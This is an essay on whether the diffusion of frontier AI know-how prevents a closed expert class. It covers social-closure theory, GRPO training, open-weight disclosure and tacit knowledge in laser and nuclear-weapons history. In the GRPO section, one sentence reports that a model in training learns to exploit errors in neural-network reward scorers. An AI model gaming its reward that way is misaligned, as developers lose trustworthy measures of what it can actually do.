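# Does the spread of frontier AI know-how prevent a closed class of AI experts?

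## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few organisations, called frontier labs, train them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Building these models takes know-how, meaning knowledge and skill that using them doesn't require, and few people currently have it. Some people fear that those few will become a lasting ruling class. A common reply is that their know-how spreads too fast for that, because researchers change employers, rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduce new capabilities within months, and labs publish methods and release models.

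Set out in steps, the reply is this:

1. A class of AI experts would owe its power to knowledge that few other people have.
2. That knowledge spreads to others within months.
3. A group cannot keep power that comes from a resource it cannot keep to itself.
4. Therefore no durable class of AI experts will form.

The conclusion concerns an expert class, meaning a group whose power over others comes from specialised knowledge and who pass that position on over time. Power could also concentrate without such a class, since a government or the owner of a lab could hold it without understanding how to train a model. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the broader worry that power may by default end up "in the hands of a few entities or the AI itself". Much of that worry remains even if all four steps of the argument are sound.

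### What makes a group a closed class

A closed class of experts is small, skilled and well paid, but it also excludes outsiders, holds its position over time and has power over people who do not belong to it. Many occupations have only the first three traits, and people generally do not fear being ruled by them.

The standard account of exclusion is *Open and Closed Relationships* by the German sociologist Max Weber, published in English in 1947. Weber called a social relationship closed when its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. Members keep a group open if they expect newcomers to improve their own situation, and close it if they expect to gain more from a monopoly. The same group may do both at different times. Guilds and city-states admitted members when larger numbers made them more secure, and restricted entry when they wanted to protect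 what they had. So open publication at one stage of a field is poor evidence that its practitioners will stay open later.

Weber also observed that a group closed to outsiders may let its members compete freely for everything the group monopolises. His examples are castes, guilds and stock exchange brokers. Frontier labs could likewise compete for customers, hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, and still form a closed group.

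The British sociologist Frank Parkin (1979), in *Marxism and Class Theory*, based a theory of class on social closure, the ways a group keeps outsiders from the resource that gives it its advantages. He argued that modern upper classes do this mainly through private property and academic or professional credentials. Flemmen, Toft and colleagues (2017), in *Forms of capital and modes of closure in upper class reproduction*, tested the idea on Norwegian records for about 609,000 people born between 1955 and 1964. They concluded that neither property nor credentials alone explains how closed the upper class is.

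Neither device depends on secrecy. A factory owner can shut others out even if everybody understands how the factory works, and medical licensing excludes unlicensed people even if they have read all the textbooks. According to Tholen's *Symbolic closure* (2016), the American sociologist Randall Collins went further and argued that people mostly learn managerial and professional skills on the job, so the degree that employers demand keeps outsiders away without supplying much of the knowledge the job requires.

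To be a class, a group must last as well as exclude outsiders. Weber distinguished several ways in which advantages can outlive their holder: relatives may inherit them, the holder may name a successor, or the holder may be free to sell them. Family descent is only one of these, so an expert class that chose its successors by talent could still last. Parkin saw a "permanent tension" between an upper class's need to keep access open to look legitimate and its members' wish to hand their position to their children.

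Sociologists can measure the family route into an occupation. *Class origin closure* (2026), a study of three decades of British survey data, uses the percentage of an occupation's members whose parents belonged to the "higher salariat", roughly the senior managers and professionals. This measure could show little yet about the people who build frontier models, because their occupation is less than a generation old, so any claim for or against their continuity across generations is a forecast.

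High pay is not the same as power over non-members. Parkin criticised dividing society into manual and non-manual workers because, he argued, the two groups differ in their chances in life but neither dominates the other. The American sociologist Daniel Bell (1957) had earlier made a related distinction between an upper class, which has privileges and can pass them on, and a ruling group. He argued that belonging to the upper class no longer meant belonging to the ruling group. AI researchers who grew rich and left their shares to their children would be an upper class in Bell's sense, but they would be an expert class only if their knowledge let them decide matters for other people.

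Parkin identified classes by how they treat outsiders. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, argued that Parkin had reversed cause and effect. In Cohen's view, a dominant class excludes others because it is already dominant, and exclusion protects its position. This objection applies to both sides of the AI debate, because whether experts can guard their know-how matters only if know-how is what gives them power in the first place.

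### The "new class" thesis

The idea that educated experts will displace the owners of property is much older than AI. King and Szelényi's *Theories of the New Class* interprets the last century as a history of attempts by different groups of highly educated people to gain ultimate power. Two versions of the idea from the 1970s are closest to the present fear of a closed class of AI experts.

In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), Bell argued that theoretical knowledge was becoming the central resource of advanced economies. Power would be based on technical skill and reached through education. In *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979), Alvin Gouldner described intellectuals and technical experts as a class whose capital was each member's control of special languages and techniques. A review in Partisan Review (1980) concluded that this new class could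 be egalitarian about rents and profits while seeking guild advantages for its own kind of capital. Gouldner expected the class to rise because it was indispensable. As McGowan sums up the point in *The future of the intellectuals* (2016), capitalists depend on researchers, engineers and managers for the innovations that keep them in business, and resent this dependence.

Critics disputed that being needed puts experts in charge. If indispensability gave people power, Lewis Coser wrote in Partisan Review (1974), sanitation workers and baby sitters would be a formidable political force. In his view, a group gains power from its usefulness only when its members are willing to act together for aims beyond their occupation. Bell had also never seriously considered that employers and funders might direct the experts. A review in The New York Review of Books objected, using Bell's own account of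 nuclear weapons, that the government could not have built the bomb without scientists, but soldiers and politicians made the important decisions at every point. Bell conceded that the technical elites lacked "a sufficient common interest to make them a political class".

These objections apply to the many AI researchers who work for large companies, but less to people who are both experts and employers. Dario Amodei, for example, co-wrote an early paper on training AI systems from human preferences and now runs Anthropic, so Coser's contrast between the executive suite and the faculty club does not fit him. Where the critics are right, taking orders keeps experts from forming a class, however fast or slowly their know-how spreads.

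### What building a frontier model takes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human judgements of its answers. Training compute is the total calculation used in both stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

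*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, names three main inputs to modern AI: computing power, data and algorithms. In practice people are a fourth, since somebody has to choose the methods, prepare the data and keep thousands of chips working together. The report is about algorithmic insights, which are techniques or pieces of design knowledge that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. They include neural network designs, ways of refining a model after its main training, and ways of running a finished model at lower cost.

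Such insights bring large gains. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over twelve months that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to a threefold gain a year. Training compute for frontier models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. Effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, has therefore grown roughly fifteenfold a year. A follower who received every new method but added no chips would increase its effective compute only threefold a year.

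Know-how takes several forms. Papers, code and internal documents are explicit knowledge, or written methods, which anyone who obtains them can copy. Tacit skill is what people learn by practice or from a practitioner but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of when a training run is about to go wrong. A model's weights are know-how only in an extended sense, because they are a file that the builders used their skill to produce. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if the developer does not disclose the data or training code.

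Someone who obtains the weights of a frontier model can use it at once, without doing any research. A method doesn't come with a model to run, but it can improve every model that its new owner goes on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore regard some insights as worth more than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rival who had learned this technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but would have had an advantage in each later generation.

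The forms overlap. One training recipe may exist as code, as documentation and in its developers' heads, and access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to make it. A follower can also copy some of a leader's abilities without the weights or the recipe through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Why some insights spread more easily than others

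Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks. Transferability and shelf life affect how much an outsider gains from it. Their examples range from the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a request, or prompt, can change how a language model tackles a problem, to a lab's own training pipeline, the software that carries out a whole training run.

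| Property | What it asks | The step-by-step prompt | A training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information is there to copy? | One short phrase | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who inside the organisation needs it? | Anyone who writes prompts | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | In a prompt or in someone's memory | In code, settings, documents and the developers' heads |
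| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | Yes, if they see the prompt, and sometimes from the answers | Barely; outsiders see the finished model |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | Often, with no changes | Only after rework for other chips and software |
| Shelf life | How long before others find it or something better replaces it? | Short, since anyone may hit on it | Longer, though parts age with each generation of hardware |

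Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable a lab's insights are and how much information it takes to convey them, so the most valuable ones are not necessarily the hardest to leak. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, is a compact idea, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that such an insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is the judgement of some twenty specialists whom RAND consulted in 2025 while drawing up security levels for labs, not a count of actual leaks. It makes the rapid spread of ideas plausible but gives much less support for the rapid spread of pipelines, and a frontier model requires both.

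A leaked insight is also useful only to someone who can act on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that carrying out a stolen training recipe takes computing power, data and engineering talent. A thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

### Whom the know-how reaches

Know-how can spread to other leading labs, to rival firms and states, or to the wider public, and each would affect an expert class differently. When a method spreads from one leading lab to the next, no single lab can profit from it alone for long. But only a small group still understands it, so the labs are like Weber's stockbrokers, who compete with one another inside an exchange closed to everyone else.

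Rival firms and states widen that circle. A fast follower, a developer that reproduces a leader's new capability soon after it appears, can break the monopoly of a company or a country. The follower's own experts gain, and its customers may too, but this does not give people outside the two organisations any say over either one. The outcome could equally be two countries that each have an expert class or two that have none.

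The public mostly receives finished products. A person who downloads an open-weight model can use and adapt it, and some know-how is also within reach. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, methods for refining and prompting a model are cheap enough that small teams and even individuals could use them to strengthen publicly available models. But such people lack the resources to train a new frontier model from scratch. Wide use of AI therefore doesn't imply wide ability to build it, and only the ability to build it bears on the second step of the argument.

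### Where the argument can fail

The argument is valid only if "that knowledge" means the same knowledge in all four steps. If the experts' power rests on tacit skill and working pipelines, but what spreads is papers and compact ideas, then the spread leaves their position largely intact. Timing can produce the same mismatch. If a method takes six months to reach outsiders and the leaders replace it within five, outsiders always have an older method. The third step treats knowledge as a fixed stock that a group either keeps or loses, but a group that keeps producing new knowledge can stay ahead even if everything it discovers eventually spreads.

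The knowledge may also reach too few people to prevent a closed class. If it spreads to only ten labs or three governments, the second step of the argument is true as worded, but almost everyone else still lacks the knowledge. Weber insisted that closure comes in degrees, from the exclusive club to the party rally meant to draw the largest possible crowd. For each channel of spread, we therefore need to establish who remains outside and how far they depend on those inside.

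Lastly, power may rest on something other than knowledge. Ownership of computing power, a legal licence or control of a public office can exclude people who know how to train a frontier model, much as property and credentials do in Parkin's account. Experts might acquire such assets while their know-how is scarce and keep them after it becomes common.

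## Published methods and open-weight models

Anyone with an internet connection can read a paper or download a model, so publication can spread know-how to more people than any other channel. How much they learn depends on what the developer releases, which may be a full account of a method, a report on a model that omits the method, model weights alone, or weights with the data and code used to produce them.

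### From full papers to partial reports

Google researchers published the full design of the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The transformer drops the step-by-step processing of earlier language systems and relies only on attention, a way of calculating how much each word in a text matters to the others. It beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on a standard English-to-German translation test and took much less time to train. Other groups could rebuild the design from the paper, and OpenAI later used it for its GPT models.

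OpenAI became less open over time. In 2019 it withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, a decision that Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) treats as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases. It still published a long research paper on the next model, GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer that was first trained to predict text from public and licensed sources and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. For the GPT-5 series, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), outsiders have "a more fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts, and model pages". System cards describe a model's abilities and risks.

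A report of this kind still helps a rival somewhat. It shows that a certain level of performance is possible and roughly which approach led there, which makes it less risky for the rival to fund its own attempt. But the rival still has to work out the method.

Someone who has a model's weights can see the network's design exactly, run the model, test it, train it further and collect its answers to train another model. The weights don't show which texts the developer used, in what proportions, or what the developer tried and abandoned. Only a fully open release, with data, code and training records, provides most of that information.

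### How GRPO works

DeepSeek combined detailed papers with downloadable weights. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, described a general-purpose base model. The company's next major paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explained how it turned that base model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The central method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. One round goes as follows:

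1. The model writes a group of different answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives further credit for the required layout.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.
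4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

The number from the third step is the answer's advantage. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the formula is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only the first is correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.43.

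| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. GRPO therefore adjusts the model most strongly in response to an unusual result, whether that is a rare success on a hard question or a rare mistake on an easy one. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. So a developer needs many questions that its model gets right only some of the time, and the formula does not provide them.

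Two safeguards keep the model from changing too abruptly. Training maximises the average, over the group, of this quantity:

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_KL

Here ρ_i is the probability that the current model writes answer i, divided by the probability that the slightly older version that wrote it would do so. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more likely beyond the upper limit does not increase the objective further in the same round. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

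GRPO needs much less memory and computation than the method it replaced, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, developers train a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, removed this network and used the group's average score as the estimate instead.

DeepSeek used GRPO alone to raise its model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of words long. DeepSeek published these settings along with several warnings. It had avoided using neural networks to score reasoning problems, because a model in training learns to exploit their errors. It found that training became unstable if the clipping limit was too loose,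 and that performance suffered if the limit was too tight. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language made its reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate. Each warning can save other developers an expensive mistake, and labs used to keep such information private.

*DeepSeekMath* set out the formula for GRPO in February 2024, eleven months before the R1 paper. In its tests, GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, but readers couldn't learn from the paper how much the method would achieve on a much larger model with longer answers. Choosing which of many published ideas deserves a large training run takes judgement that a reader doesn't get from the formula.

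### What open-weight developers keep back

Developers who release weights and describe their methods usually withhold their training data, reinforcement learning tasks, and records of what failed.

Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026, illustrates the first two. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in its training data documentation. The company wrote that it used public-domain and possibly copyrighted content from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, which would be true of nearly any language model. Most of the compute used after the initial training went to reinforcement learning in what the company calls synthetic and human-created environments. An environment is a set of tasks, with the software in which a model attempts them and a way of scoring the result. The company explained some of its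 scoring methods, such as an automated grader that searches the web to check each factual claim, but a reader would still have to build the tasks.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed more about its model Kimi K3, also released in July 2026. Its statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day") lists the weights, a technical report with comparative experiments, and three pieces of training software. One of these, AgentEnv, runs large numbers of isolated environments in parallel. These releases let other developers skip some difficult engineering, and they are an exception to the idea that labs never share working pipelines. But the list includes neither the training data nor the tasks that Moonshot ran in those environments.

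Failed experiments are the hardest to trace from outside, because a finished model contains no list of the alternatives its developers rejected. Published costs also omit these experiments, so readers who see only the price of the successful run will underestimate what it takes to develop the recipe.

### Olmo 3, a fully open model

Some developers do disclose nearly everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released what they call the whole "model flow" of a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Besides the final weights, it includes:

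- the exact mix of text for each training stage, and the larger pools from which they drew it, with 9 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) for the first stage alone
- the code for cleaning data, training models and testing them
- copies of the model saved at intermediate points
- the training logs

They also released samples of the data small enough for people with little computing power to experiment on.

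Access to Olmo 3's training data allows research that weights alone do not. To test whether a method like GRPO improves reasoning, developers usually apply it to an open-weight model whose earlier training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, further training may only bring out answers the model has already seen. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones because of such contamination. With Olmo 3, a researcher can search the data to rule this out. An outsider who has a published method but no training data may therefore misjudge whether the method works.

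The largest version, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The figure covers applying an existing recipe, and Ettinger and colleagues note that major changes or new research ideas could have made the schedule much longer. A well-funded university could perhaps afford the run, but the research that led to the recipe would cost more.

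Olmo 3 is fully open and competitive for its size. Its best version scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics test, against 70.9% for a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, although the Alibaba model did better on graduate-level science questions, 67.3% to 57.5%. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as either model. Outsiders can learn how to build a good small model from fully open projects, but knowledge of the problems that appear only at much larger scale, and of how to solve them, remains mostly within the companies that work at that scale.

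### Downloads are shifting to less transparent models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured how common disclosure is among the models people use. It analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Trained annotators examined 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads, for details that the site does not record reliably.

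Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. The share for models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models with undisclosed data more often than models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires detailed information about the data. The share of downloads with no documented licence also rose, from 17.3% to 31.2%.

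These figures describe what people downloaded, so they can change without any developer becoming more secretive. In the early years, most downloads were of small models that classify text or convert it into numbers for search, and many of those came from a research culture where disclosure was normal. Part of the decline reflects users' move to systems that generate text, images and video. The decline still matters for the spread of know-how, because these newer systems are much closer to frontier models and anyone trying to catch up would need their data. The study ends in August 2025, so it covers none of the leading open-weight models of late 2026.

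### Who releases open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the largest, though Moonshot conceded when announcing it that it trailed the best closed models of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM-5 series. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills as of October 2026, some months behind the leading closed models. DeepSeek has followed V3 and R1 with DeepSeek V4. American open-weight models include Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Google's Gemma 4. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presents it as a base for customers to adapt.

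Thinking Machines has been more open than OpenAI, where its founder, Mira Murati, worked when the lab withheld GPT-2. It published Inkling's full weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits nearly any use. This also suits its business, because it sells a service for customising models. Axios cautions that later models may not be open, and suggests that the company could decide case by case according to risk.

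Moonshot now shares more about its technology but has tightened its licence terms. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only very large commercial users to display the model's name. With K3, large businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). According to the newsletter Interconnected, the threshold is $20 million in annual revenue, which almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds. Companies can still use K3 internally or build it into their own products, but Moonshot now has a claim on the revenue of companies that sell it as a service.

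Like Weber's guilds, AI developers seem to open up or close as their interests change. A company that is behind the leaders can gain users, outside contributions and reputation by opening its models, and it has less to lose from copying. If it catches up, it has less reason to stay open. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can close its next model, which usually matters more because models become outdated within months.

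### Do labs hold few important secrets?

The labs' silence about methods hardly matters if they have little left to hide. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for a version of this view in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He estimates that access to a frontier lab's private information would help him about as much as seeing public information and industry rumours 2.5 months early. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. He considers algorithms and network designs historically the least important part of what insiders know, mainly because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data.

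Kimi K3 is evidence for his view. Moonshot reports that K3's new design, together with better training and data recipes, turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did a year earlier. The industry's long-run pace is about 2.8 times a year, so a company near the frontier made roughly a normal year's progress in methods and then published much of how it did so. If the leading labs had many techniques unknown to outsiders, a company with fewer chips and no access to those techniques would probably fall further behind.

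Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months, however, covers only knowledge that would help him make AI safe, and he believes that many technical details have little bearing on that. It doesn't show whether an outsider could build a frontier model. A hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the clipping limit in GRPO) may be useless to a safety researcher but save an engineer weeks of work. Shlegeris also talks to lab employees often and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks of proprietary information, so an outsider without those contacts is further behind than he is.

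He also thinks that secrecy about data mixes is not very important, but Thinking Machines' results are evidence against this. The company previewed Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion and matches or exceeds the larger model on many tests. The company credits improvements to the data and the recipe used in the first stage of training, and how to choose data is among the things that open-weight developers most often withhold. The smaller model did not match Inkling on everything, though. It answered only 20.9% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 43.9% for Inkling.

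The argument from the small gap is also weaker because, as Shlegeris mentions in a footnote, developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation. Developers who train on a leading model's answers can nearly match that model's performance while knowing much less about how to produce such a model unaided, so the gap in performance understates the gap in methods.

AI labs have also kept some important discoveries secret. According to Shlegeris, Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which specify how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the technique, which suggests that even the leading labs are unsure of what the others know. In both cases the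 knowledge eventually became public. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that "nothing stays secret forever" and describe a recurring cycle in which a frontier lab makes an advance and others identify, reverse-engineer and copy it.

That evidence fits the claim that secrets are short-lived better than the claim that there are few of them. The difference matters because a steady supply of short-lived secrets can still keep an expert class ahead. Shlegeris expects the labs' information advantage to shrink in the near term, while competition forces them to release models quickly, but thinks it may grow after that. If a lab's own AI systems sped up its research, it might get so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best model, and outsiders would lose their main source of information about it.

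### Using a model and building the next one

Adapting an open-weight model has become easy. Thinking Machines demonstrated this by asking the model Inkling to retrain itself to avoid the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it and checked the result in about 27 minutes. A large community does similar work by hand. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly compress and repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that such intermediaries increasingly decide which models ordinary developers can use in practice.

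Open-weight models give many people some independence from the labs. A hospital or government office that runs its own copy of a model doesn't lose it when the maker raises prices or withdraws the product. But most users can't run the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires a cluster of expensive chips. In 2025, half of all downloads from Hugging Face were of models with no more than 406 million parameters, less than a thousandth of K3's size.

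Adapting a model does not teach a person how to make its successor. The 27-minute job started from a network already trained on 45 trillion tokens and involved none of the decisions behind that training. When Moonshot or Z.ai releases a better model, the people who adapt models can switch to it. If these companies stopped releasing weights, the same people could keep refining the models they had downloaded for some time, but most of them could not train a replacement.

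Inkling is the best evidence that public know-how can help a newcomer build a model. Thinking Machines trained it from scratch as its first major model. The company says one key part of the design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Each layer contains 256 specialised sub-networks, and for each token the model selects only six of them, along with two that are always active, which makes a very large network cheaper to run. After the initial training, the company used answers from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to prepare Inkling for reinforcement learning. An American newcomer thus used two Chinese companies' releases to produce a competitive model, though not a frontier one.

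Besides published know-how, Thinking Machines had $2 billion raised before it released any product, access to Nvidia's latest chips for training, and a founder who had spent years at OpenAI. Inkling shows that a rich and experienced team can enter the field with the help of open releases, but it is much weaker evidence that a team with only the papers and the weights could do the same.

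## Researchers who change labs and the unwritten skill they carry

Thinking Machines could draw on published methods when it built Inkling, but its founder and several of her colleagues had also learned the work at OpenAI. People who change employers take tacit skill with them, along with any methods they remember. How much this adds depends on how much someone can do with written sources alone, which sociologists have studied in older technologies.

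### Building a laser from written instructions

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building the TEA laser, a kind of gas laser, passed between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the laser in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. It was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain.

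Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several groups had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how, and four of them involved people who moved for a long period.

Collins later gave an example of what the papers left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the wire to the top of the laser was too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the laser, and would have built one too.

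Some omissions were deliberate. Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more, and one told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on the impression that certain metal parts needed very precise machining, which another laboratory tried and found impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, with complete success. Experienced people can therefore pass on mistaken beliefs as well as skill.

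Collins allowed that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without contact with its builders, or even reading about it. A British and a French laboratory had a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. Lacking the original builders' tacit knowledge seems to have delayed a strong group by months, while the weaker groups depended on help.

### What nuclear weapons programmes needed besides documents

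MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar case for a much larger technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". Documents would not be enough to copy the weapons, so later builders would have to go through something like the original invention again.

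The early history of the weapons gives this some support. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, adds that Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project.

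Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to create an industry to produce the material for the bomb in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The British case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on people who move. Britain had scientists who had worked on the bomb project, and they still ran into many practical problems, perhaps because each had seen only part of a project with several thousand staff.

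*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in an American intelligence journal, describes a cleaner comparison. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, and worked for the same government, yet their first two tests failed. But they had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos, which complicates even this comparison.

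Very few people had the full skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen in 1995, and Dennis puts it at 50 even at the height of the Cold War. He reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer. Scarce tacit knowledge can evidently stay within a small group for decades. But those designers did not govern anyone, which fits the objection to Bell that soldiers and politicians made the decisions about nuclear weapons.

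### The Nth Country Experiment

An American government experiment in the 1960s is evidence to the contrary. From 1964 to 1967, the laboratory at Livermore employed young physicists with no nuclear weapons experience to find out whether they could design a weapon from unclassified sources. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

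How well the physicists did remains uncertain, because the government has released only a heavily redacted version of their report. A weapons designer told them afterwards that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). But two specialists who reviewed the design at the time thought the physicists' confidence in it was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), found no sign in the summary report that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned.

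The physicists' task was also easier than the phrase "public sources" implies. They could describe a test in writing and send it through an intermediary to experienced weapons designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. This gave them indirect access to people whose knowledge they were supposed to do without. They also produced only a design on paper, so the experiment did not test the manufacturing and assembly skills that had held up other programmes.

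Even so, the experiment is good evidence that capable newcomers can make a lot of progress by reading. One of the physicists said that their big advantage over the inventors was knowing that a bomb could work. Other AI developers gain the same advantage whenever a leading lab announces a new capability, even if it withholds the method.

Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer. He adds that skill can be built into equipment. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine for it. Training software such as Moonshot's AgentEnv may similarly contain some of the engineering skill behind AI models. But software can contain only what somebody has already worked out, so frontier practitioners would keep an advantage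 in whatever is newest.

### What a departing researcher can carry

Researchers who change labs take with them methods small enough to remember, knowledge of what failed, judgement and contacts. They are not allowed to take code, data or internal documents.

Methods are the most obvious thing researchers take to a new lab, and usually the first to lose value. A researcher might remember which form of reward worked, or roughly how much of each kind of text went into the best data mix.

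Knowing what failed can save a new employer more time and computing power than knowing what worked. If a lab has spent six weeks and thousands of chips on an approach that failed, a former team member can keep a competitor from repeating the effort by advising against a similar plan, without explaining why.

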